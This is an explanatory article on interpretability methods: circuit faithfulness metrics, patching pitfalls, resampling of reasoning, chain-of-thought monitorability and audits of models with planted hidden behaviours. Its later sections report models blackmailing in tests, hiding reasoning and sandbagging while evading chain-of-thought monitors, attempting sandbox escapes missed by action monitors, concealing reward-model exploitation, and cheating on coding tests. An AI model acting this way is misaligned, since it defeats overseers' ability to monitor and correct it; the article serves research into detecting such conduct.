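The 26-head circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%. The circuit did not fully pass the completeness test. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes, affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a worst-case search found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, compared with the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so testing faithfulness alone would not have shown that heads were missing, but random removals did.

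An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. In this invented example, the circuit looks perfect:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 140% |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −25% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 140% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 500% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The circuit gives the wrong answer to the second prompt and is much too confident on the fourth. The 100% comes from dividing one average by the other. Averaging the four percentages instead gives 189%.

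### Scores that depend on the method of removal

Both problems occur in the real circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the recovered share varied so much between prompts that the middle half of the values could span 50 percentage points. A few prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

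Miller and colleagues then varied how they removed everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with averages. Replacing individual connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when done at the token positions specified in the circuit. This is a problem because replacing connections best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Scores fell when activations from other prompts were used instead of averages, and when components were removed at every token position. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

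The choice of removal method partly determines what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching that edge changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the calculation. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, so ACDC seemed to fail when it used patching. When scored against the edges that matter under patching, ACDC and two other discovery methods recovered the circuit perfectly. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that switching the removal method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

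A stronger criticism is that the wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts and counted how often it gave the same answer as the model on another set. Across four tasks in pretrained models, with circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the model's answers in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

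Some of this disagreement is unsurprising. The two scores measure different things, and a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer. The answer-matching test also removes the rest of the model, so it isn't a neutral measure. But the losses were sometimes too big to explain this way. Geng and colleagues edited known circuits by hand and compared them in pairs. On the year task, when they used zeros to calculate faithfulness, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, it matched about 26 percentage points fewer answers on average. They attribute this to the altered inputs that a circuit receives once everything around it has been replaced. Restoring some of the original inputs corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 misranked pairs, although they had selected those 100 pairs.

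### Backups, suppressors and joint effects

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. They guess that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks with backup components.

Backup heads also distort the scores of single components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary noising gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate for the damage when the name movers are patched. The paper's method patches some components while holding randomly chosen later ones at their original values, so that those can't compensate. This changed the scores to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

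The same researchers test a finished circuit by patching it and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. They then subtract the average damage to the model's other tasks, because removing a head that every task needs would also destroy the behaviour. On five tasks in models with up to 8 billion parameters, their circuits did better on both measures than circuits from gradient-based methods, and at least as well as those from exact patching of single heads.

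Leaving out components that suppress the answer causes the opposite problem. A circuit without the negative name movers, for example, can prefer "Mary" more strongly than the model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the model. That circuit is a poor explanation of the model, even if it performs the task well.

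Other components matter mainly in combination. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took the activation at the end of an instruction about an animal, such as "state whether or not it can fly", and patched it into a prompt with the animal's name but no instruction. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, patching certain pairs of layers together raised the right answer's rank and logit by more than the sum of the layers' separate effects, so a search that scored each layer alone would have undervalued both.

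A faithful circuit may also combine several mechanisms. Sun found that Gemma-2-2B's addition circuits fell into roughly five groups depending on the number of digits, and that swapping the order of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on arithmetic in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on the Mary and John task. The circuit found on the Mary and John task scored 1.06 on that task and 0.15 on arithmetic. A circuit of the same size found on a mixture of the two scored 0.92 and 0.84 on the two tasks. Someone who treated the mixture as one task could not have told from these scores that it contained two.

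### The dispute over patching directions

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation instead of the whole vector. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that this can create an illusion. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and is (1, 0) for the France prompt and (−1, 0) for the Italy prompt. Later layers ignore the first number. They would promote "Paris" in response to the second number, but that number is always zero in practice. Patching the whole France activation into the Italy run therefore does nothing.

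The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching only along that direction adds (1, 1) to the Italy activation and gives (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the answer moves towards "Paris". The patch has taken information that no later part of the model uses and moved it into a pathway that the model doesn't use for this. The result therefore makes it look as if the diagonal carries the country to the output, which is false.

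Makelov and colleagues found directions that behaved like this in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, and others in factual recall. They suggested removing the part of a direction that can't influence later layers and checking whether the effect remains. They still saw some use for the method, and showed a direction that held up in a place where the known circuit suggested looking.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the main technique for finding such directions, replied in 2024. They showed that explanations everyone would consider good can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the proposed check can reject them. They also attributed the examples from real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

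The arithmetic above is undisputed and shows that a successful patch along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that direction. It is less clear how often patches succeed along directions the model doesn't use, and whether the check can tell good directions from bad ones. One warning sign is that patching the direction has a large effect while patching the whole activation has almost none, although opposing effects within the same activation could also cause this.

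### Simple tasks and shared benchmarks

Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". That was sensible for a first attempt, but we can infer little from success on it about behaviours that nobody can reduce to a few simple steps, such as deceiving a user. According to *CircuitKIT*, the work of building matched prompts has also kept most circuit research on the same few tasks.

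The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. It includes two much-studied tasks (the Mary and John sentences, and arithmetic) and two that researchers had rarely or never examined this way (simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions). It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so 0 is a perfect score and overshooting 1 makes a method's score worse. Researchers who want high performance instead can use a separate score that rewards it.

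The table shows this distance for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the benchmark.

| Task | Random edges | Edge attribution patching | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The methods do almost perfectly on the familiar tasks and clearly worse on the others, as one would expect if researchers had picked tasks that suit their methods. Even the good scores are slightly inflated because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the measure gives circuits containing half the model as much weight as tiny ones, and almost any ranking works for circuits that large.

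Later entries have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples. Discarding these edges scored 0.01–0.04 on the Mary and John task in all four models, but did poorly on multiple choice in Llama, at 0.45. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported the best distance on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. In October, the method from *Slaying the Hydra* beat a recent rival's published circuits on the public test set.

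MIB also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked the true edges above the others 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact patching of single edges did so 28% of the time. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they note that it also tests each edge separately and so can miss effects that edges have together.

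Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model uses a particular human concept, such as carrying a one in addition. The model is given "17 + 25", which involves a carry, and its supposed "carry" activation is replaced with the one from "30 + 47", which doesn't. If the explanation is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, the best method got the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer. This low figure could mean that the methods missed the right direction or that the model adds some other way. On the easy science questions, the best results in Llama were 100% for the answer the model gives, but only 84% for that answer's position in the list of options, which the model is supposed to work out first. Sparse autoencoder features did no better in this part than ordinary neurons.

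Barez and colleagues propose judging any explanation on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match real patching effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it holds under new random seeds and rewordings, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether it helps people predict or fix the model. They also ask researchers to compare results with those from an equal number of random components, and to report failures alongside successes. They estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

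Their framework would catch many of the faults above, but some of its formulas need care. For example, "behavioural coverage" counts the prompts on which patching the components has a large effect in either direction, so a component that pushes towards the wrong answer counts as covering the prompt. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that running the full framework, especially the studies with people, may cost too much for large projects.

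### Tests on large models

Once researchers have a circuit, they need only one extra run per prompt to check its faithfulness, and one more to see whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. They can therefore run both checks on almost any model they can patch. Lieberum and colleagues tested their chosen components in Chinchilla individually and together, and tested their description of the heads on new answer labels. Prakash and colleagues patched whole residual stream vectors in the 405-billion-parameter Llama, so they had no circuit of heads to test for completeness or minimality. Anthropic tested its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing features in the original model.

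A full completeness test takes too much compute to run. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and each subset needs one run of the circuit and one of the model. On the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, that would take over 9,000 GPU-hours for a single 1,000-token prompt. Researchers therefore have to sample subsets, as Wang and colleagues did. Random samples made their circuit look complete, which suggests also searching deliberately for the subsets where the circuit and the model differ most.

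### Automated researchers

ACDC automates the search for edges, but people still have to explain them. Newer systems automate more of the process. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that find circuits. Because an agent could earn a high faithfulness score by exploiting the reward, the paper also checks whether the agent's circuit contains the components that people found earlier, whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails.

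These checks are useful, but a bad circuit could pass them. The human circuits are incomplete and depend on a removal method, and beating a random selection of edges is easy. The comparisons by Geng and colleagues are more demanding because they compare a circuit with a strong alternative of equal size. They also support the worry about rewards, because an agent trained on faithfulness would learn to choose the worse circuit whenever it scores higher.

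Language-model agents can also propose explanations and design their own experiments. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT built MAIA, an agent that studies neurons in image models. They tested it partly on artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew. On real neurons, MAIA's descriptions predicted activations about as well as human experts' descriptions did. But it needed supervision, because it could look for evidence that confirmed its first guess or draw conclusions from too few examples. These tests also measured how well MAIA could describe what activates a neuron, which is easier than explaining how a circuit works.

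To trust a circuit proposed by an agent, a researcher would want the circuit to work on prompts the agent never saw and under an ablation method that wasn't used to reward the agent. The agent should also have to predict the result of a new patch before anyone runs it, as Prakash and colleagues did.

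## Studying long reasoning and multi-step tasks

The circuits in the previous section mostly produce a single token, such as "Mary" or the next part of a year. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents also call tools and act on the results. Researchers can still patch an activation in such a model, but it is much harder to tell what the patch did.

### Why long outputs are hard to patch

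Standard activation patching needs two runs that correspond position by position. A researcher can write two prompts that match, but the model's responses to them won't match. One might begin "Let me recall" and the other "The user wants", and by the hundredth token they no longer correspond. There is also no obvious pair of logits to subtract when the output is a long program or a series of commands.

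Each token a model generates depends on the text before it, including its own earlier output. If a patch at token 50 changes one word, everything after it depends on both the new word and the patched activation. A researcher can avoid this by holding the original text fixed and measuring how the patch changes the probability of each token in it. But this leaves out how the patch would change the text itself, which may be its main effect.

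Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. If a model gets a question right half the time, 100 runs measure that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference in accuracy between 100 patched and 100 unpatched runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so an effect smaller than about 14 points could be due to chance.

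Tool use makes reruns harder to set up, because each one should start with the same files, accounts and web pages. For one sabotage test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers took unfinished sessions that employees had started with a coding agent. They restored each workspace and rebuilt services such as storage and access control in an isolated environment.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

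*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studies sentences instead of activations. It measures how a model's final answers would change if the model had written something else at a given point. The method only requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, so it works without access to activations.

They studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its much larger R1. From 1,000 maths problems they chose ten that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 transcripts averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. To score a sentence, they did the following:

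1. Cut the transcript just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut it just after the sentence, and do the same.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

The third step can change the measured divergence a great deal. Suppose 80% of the continuations that include the sentence are correct. Of the 100 that start before it, 40 begin with nearly the same sentence, and 32 of those are correct, while only 18 of the other 60 are. Without the filter, the comparison is between 50% and 80% correct, a divergence of 0.22. Removing the 40 similar continuations lowers the 50% to 30% and raises the divergence to 0.58.

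An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations had the largest effects, but resampling gave the highest scores to sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step. This makes sense because once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily until sentence 13, where it generated a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The older method did not detect the importance of this sentence because it forced the model to answer before it had done the conversion.

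A sentence can also get a low score because the model would have reached the same conclusion another way, much as backup heads hide the effect of the name movers. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully handle this. In their late 2025 follow-up, *Thought Branches*, they resampled again whenever the removed idea reappeared later in the transcript. Important planning statements tended to come back, but keeping them out had large effects.

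The follow-up also examined test scenarios in which models blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model then did so. An auditor who read those transcripts would naturally have assumed that this stated motive caused the blackmail.

*Thought Anchors* also looked inside the model, with less conclusive results. Some attention heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that express plans or doubts. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The resulting estimates of how much one sentence affects another correlated only weakly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected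 because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. But blocking also puts the model in a state it would never normally be in, so the resampling results are probably more reliable.

### What resampling costs

Suppose a transcript has 100 sentences and each continuation runs for 5,000 tokens. Then

$$100 \text{ sentences} \times 100 \text{ resamples} \times 5{,}000 \text{ tokens} = 50 \text{ million generated tokens}$$

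for one transcript. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is $500. The total would be twice as high if each sentence needed two new sets of continuations, but the set that starts after sentence 12 also serves as the set that starts before sentence 13. Continuations from late in a transcript are usually shorter, so the transcripts in *Thought Anchors* would need about 30 million tokens each.

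A researcher could avoid most of this computation by running 10 resamples per sentence and then 100 for each of the ten most promising sentences, which takes 10 million tokens. However, with 10 resamples the standard error on a 50% success rate is 16 percentage points, so the first pass would miss many moderate effects.

Resampling identifies an important sentence but not the components that produced it. Combining it with an exhaustive patching sweep would take far more compute. The hypothetical model in the section on costs has 6,500 heads and MLPs, so patching each one at a single token and sampling 100 continuations per patch would require generating 3.25 billion tokens. Attribution patching doesn't solve this problem, because choosing a token is a discrete step and an ordinary backward pass can't carry a gradient from the final answer back through the generated text.

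### Patching a single decision

Researchers can make patching manageable again by studying one choice within a long transcript. Suppose an agent that is clearing disk space has to choose between "delete" and "archive" after reading a file's description. The researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Treat everything up to the choice as the prompt.
2. Make a second version in which one earlier fact is different, such as "backed up" instead of "not backed up", and adjust the wording so that the tokens line up.
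3. Patch between the two versions and measure the logit for "delete" minus the logit for "archive".
4. Apply the patches with the largest effects, let the agent continue many times, and check whether the final outcome changes too.

The first three steps need no sampling, so the researcher can use gradients to choose the patches. The fourth step is necessary because an agent that first picks "archive" might still delete the file two commands later.

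Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used attribution patching to locate reasoning behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. They gave 500 tasks to three models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained to imitate R1, and had GPT-4o label the behaviours in the transcripts. For each behaviour and layer, they averaged the residual stream over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, from which the model predicts the passage's first token. They subtracted the overall average to get a candidate steering vector, then used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector at the preceding token would change the model's next-token predictions.

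The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, the researchers chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter one. They ignored high scores in early layers where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors generally increased the frequency of the behaviours, and subtracting the vectors reduced it.

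The steering results are better evidence than the layer scores. Venhoff and colleagues describe their metric as the KL divergence of the next-token prediction. If this means the divergence from the model's own unpatched output, both the metric and its gradient are zero before the patch, and the estimate would be useless. Anyone repeating the experiment could avoid this by using a logit difference, such as the logit for "Wait" minus the logit for the word the model would otherwise have written. The steering vectors were averages over many transcripts, so they show where the model represents backtracking in general but not why it backtracked in a particular case.

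### Reasoning that models don't write down

All sentence-level methods depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. That became less safe to assume in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models competition maths problems and makes them answer without written working. It then estimates how long a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a time of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

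In December the institute published a broader study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which found that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the study's figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for earlier models, based on the time a strong competition student would take. The exact numbers are uncertain, but both versions show a large jump.

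OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in writing. Some of these tasks required an immediate number as the answer, so Astra couldn't have done its working in a tool call or in the answer itself. When Astra is allowed to write, its chains of thought are often shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. This explains most of the drop in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought alone. When the researchers compared chains of similar length, the monitors did about as well on both models in some tests but not in others. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

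Astra can also fill its chain of thought with text unrelated to the question. When OpenAI's researchers asked it a history question and told it not to think about the question, it described sunlight crossing a desk and then answered correctly. The two earlier models named their likely answer in the chain of thought despite the instruction. Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so this example is stronger evidence of control over the text than of hidden calculation.

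Anthropic has another kind of evidence besides Lindsey's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at unwritten reasoning. According to cheema, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The judge's scale doesn't require the awareness to be absent from the text, so these figures aren't rates of unwritten reasoning. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov cites a figure for unstated awareness in an earlier model: in about 29% of test sessions, activations indicated that the model represented the session as a test without saying so.

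The trend may be hard to reverse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, which is the goal of pretraining. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable.

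When a model reasons without writing out its steps, activations become more valuable, because a researcher can't resample a sentence that the model never wrote. Ordinary patching also becomes usable again for some problems. If a model answers a maths problem immediately, the researcher can change one number in the problem, patch between the two versions and compare the logits of the two answers. The circuit may be much more complicated than the one for capitals, but the experiment has the same form.

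OpenAI says it is investigating monitors that read activations. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI currently has no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Reading the transcript first

Reading the model's written reasoning is still a sensible first step. In the example above, it takes one pass over 5,000 tokens, while resampling every sentence requires generating 50 million. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several developers and safety organisations, called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, but worth using alongside others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

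This remains true of Astra on average, although the advantage has shrunk. Astra also still seems to need written reasoning for hard problems. In one test, OpenAI told it to do a coding task while secretly solving a maths problem that would normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of these problems, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time.

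Monitoring a model's actions alone is not reliable. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escapes attempted by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards turned off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to attempt an escape.

An investigator could first read the transcript and actions, then resample around any sentence that seems to explain what the model did. This takes 200 continuations per sentence, or about a million tokens. If the sentence changes the outcome, the investigator can use activation patching on the decision it contains to find the components involved.

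Starting with activations makes more sense when the chain of thought is empty, or when the suspected behaviour, such as deliberately failing a test, needs little reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The answers themselves would not have helped much, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

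## Using interpretability in a safety audit

When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to fail questions on purpose, they already knew why it was failing. In a real safety audit, investigators usually start with a suspicion or a transcript in which the model did something odd. They have to find out what the model is doing, why, and whether it would do the same with real users.

### The steps of an audit

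Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of tools it had called. In one transcript, a user gave it an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output, and told the model to report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. An audit of a problem like this can follow seven steps, shown here with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about this case:

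1. Define the suspected property. "Dishonesty" would be too vague, since 491 is correct. The auditor needs something testable, such as presenting an answer as the tool's when the tool returned something else.
2. Run behavioural tests. Developers stage scenarios, read transcripts and use AI agents that question the model automatically, which is how Anthropic found this problem. None of this involves patching.
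3. Search the activations for leads. On frontier models, auditors use probes, sparse autoencoder features and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. Here the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result. An exhaustive patching sweep would take too much compute at this stage, because transcripts are long.
4. Form a hypothesis. The researchers guessed that the model relied on its own earlier answer and neglected the tool's. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore thought that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.
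5. Test the hypothesis by intervention. Steering is the usual choice on frontier models, and patching belongs here too. In this case the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates causal effects from gradients. It showed features for "ends with 91" active on the original problem, and the model attended more to its own answer than to the tool's.
6. Confirm the result by an independent method. The graph partly did this as well, because it used sparse autoencoder features and not the verbal descriptions. Auditors can also reword the prompt, search the training data, or patch if they have only steered so far.
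7. Report the finding, including how often the behaviour occurred and which checks failed. Developers mostly do this in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

An exact patch would have tested the fourth step more directly. The auditor could write a second version of the problem whose answer is 493, and leave the tool's result at 492 in both. The auditor would then take the activations that seem to store the model's own answer in the second version and patch them into the first. If the model then answered 493, a number that appears nowhere in the first transcript, the result would be hard to explain unless the answer came from the patched activations.

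Auditors rarely use activation patching on frontier models. It requires a matched pair of prompts, so the auditor has to know what to vary between them, which often becomes clear only late in an investigation.

In the same audit, the researchers traced one problem to its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data. That data is better evidence than another reading of the activations because it comes from outside the model.

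### Exercises with planted behaviours

Real audits rarely have such a clear answer, so researchers test their methods on models in which colleagues have planted a hidden flaw. In a well-known exercise from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. (A reward model grades answers during training.) They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

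Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth had only API access, without the model's activations or training data, so the exercise doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

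The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
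| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools, prefilling, user sampling and text completion, need no access to activations. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion, it continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper model supplied many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper model, the three tools did no better than chat.

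Interpretability tools gave smaller and less reliable gains. With the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on the first kind of model and 3.8 on the second. The five tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts an intermediate activation into predicted tokens) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). They did not include activation patching.

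Some tools helped much more with particular behaviours than they did on average. One planted behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. On one model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

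Even with good evidence, the agent sometimes failed to make the right diagnosis. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering was misleading because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. A more capable agent might have handled both cases better. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the tool itself, though they think this may become less true as agents improve.

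Part of the black-box tools' lead may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, as expected, since that training had taught them to produce such text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. In another 2025 exercise, black-box methods weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

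Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Narrow fine-tuning apparently leaves a small, readable trace, but a fault that developed gradually over months of training might not leave one. The same doubt applies to Shone and Dunlap's work of November 2026, in which certain neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their method does suit audits in one way, because it doesn't need labelled examples of the behaviour, which auditors seldom have.

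All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, and the agent was told this. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a normal model, or whether it could identify a model as normal.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their auditing agent a harder version of the 2025 exercise, without the training data. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

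1. The first copy, called the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The activation $h$ takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt.
2. The verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description and predicts the original activation, $\hat h$.
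4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller still.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders for Claude models scored 0.6–0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20–40% of the variation in the activations.

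This score does not measure whether the description is readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. They admit that this introduces unknown biases. An auditor might partly be reading what Opus 4.5 expects a model to think.

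The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also largely matched sparse autoencoder features.

The best evidence comes from interventions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

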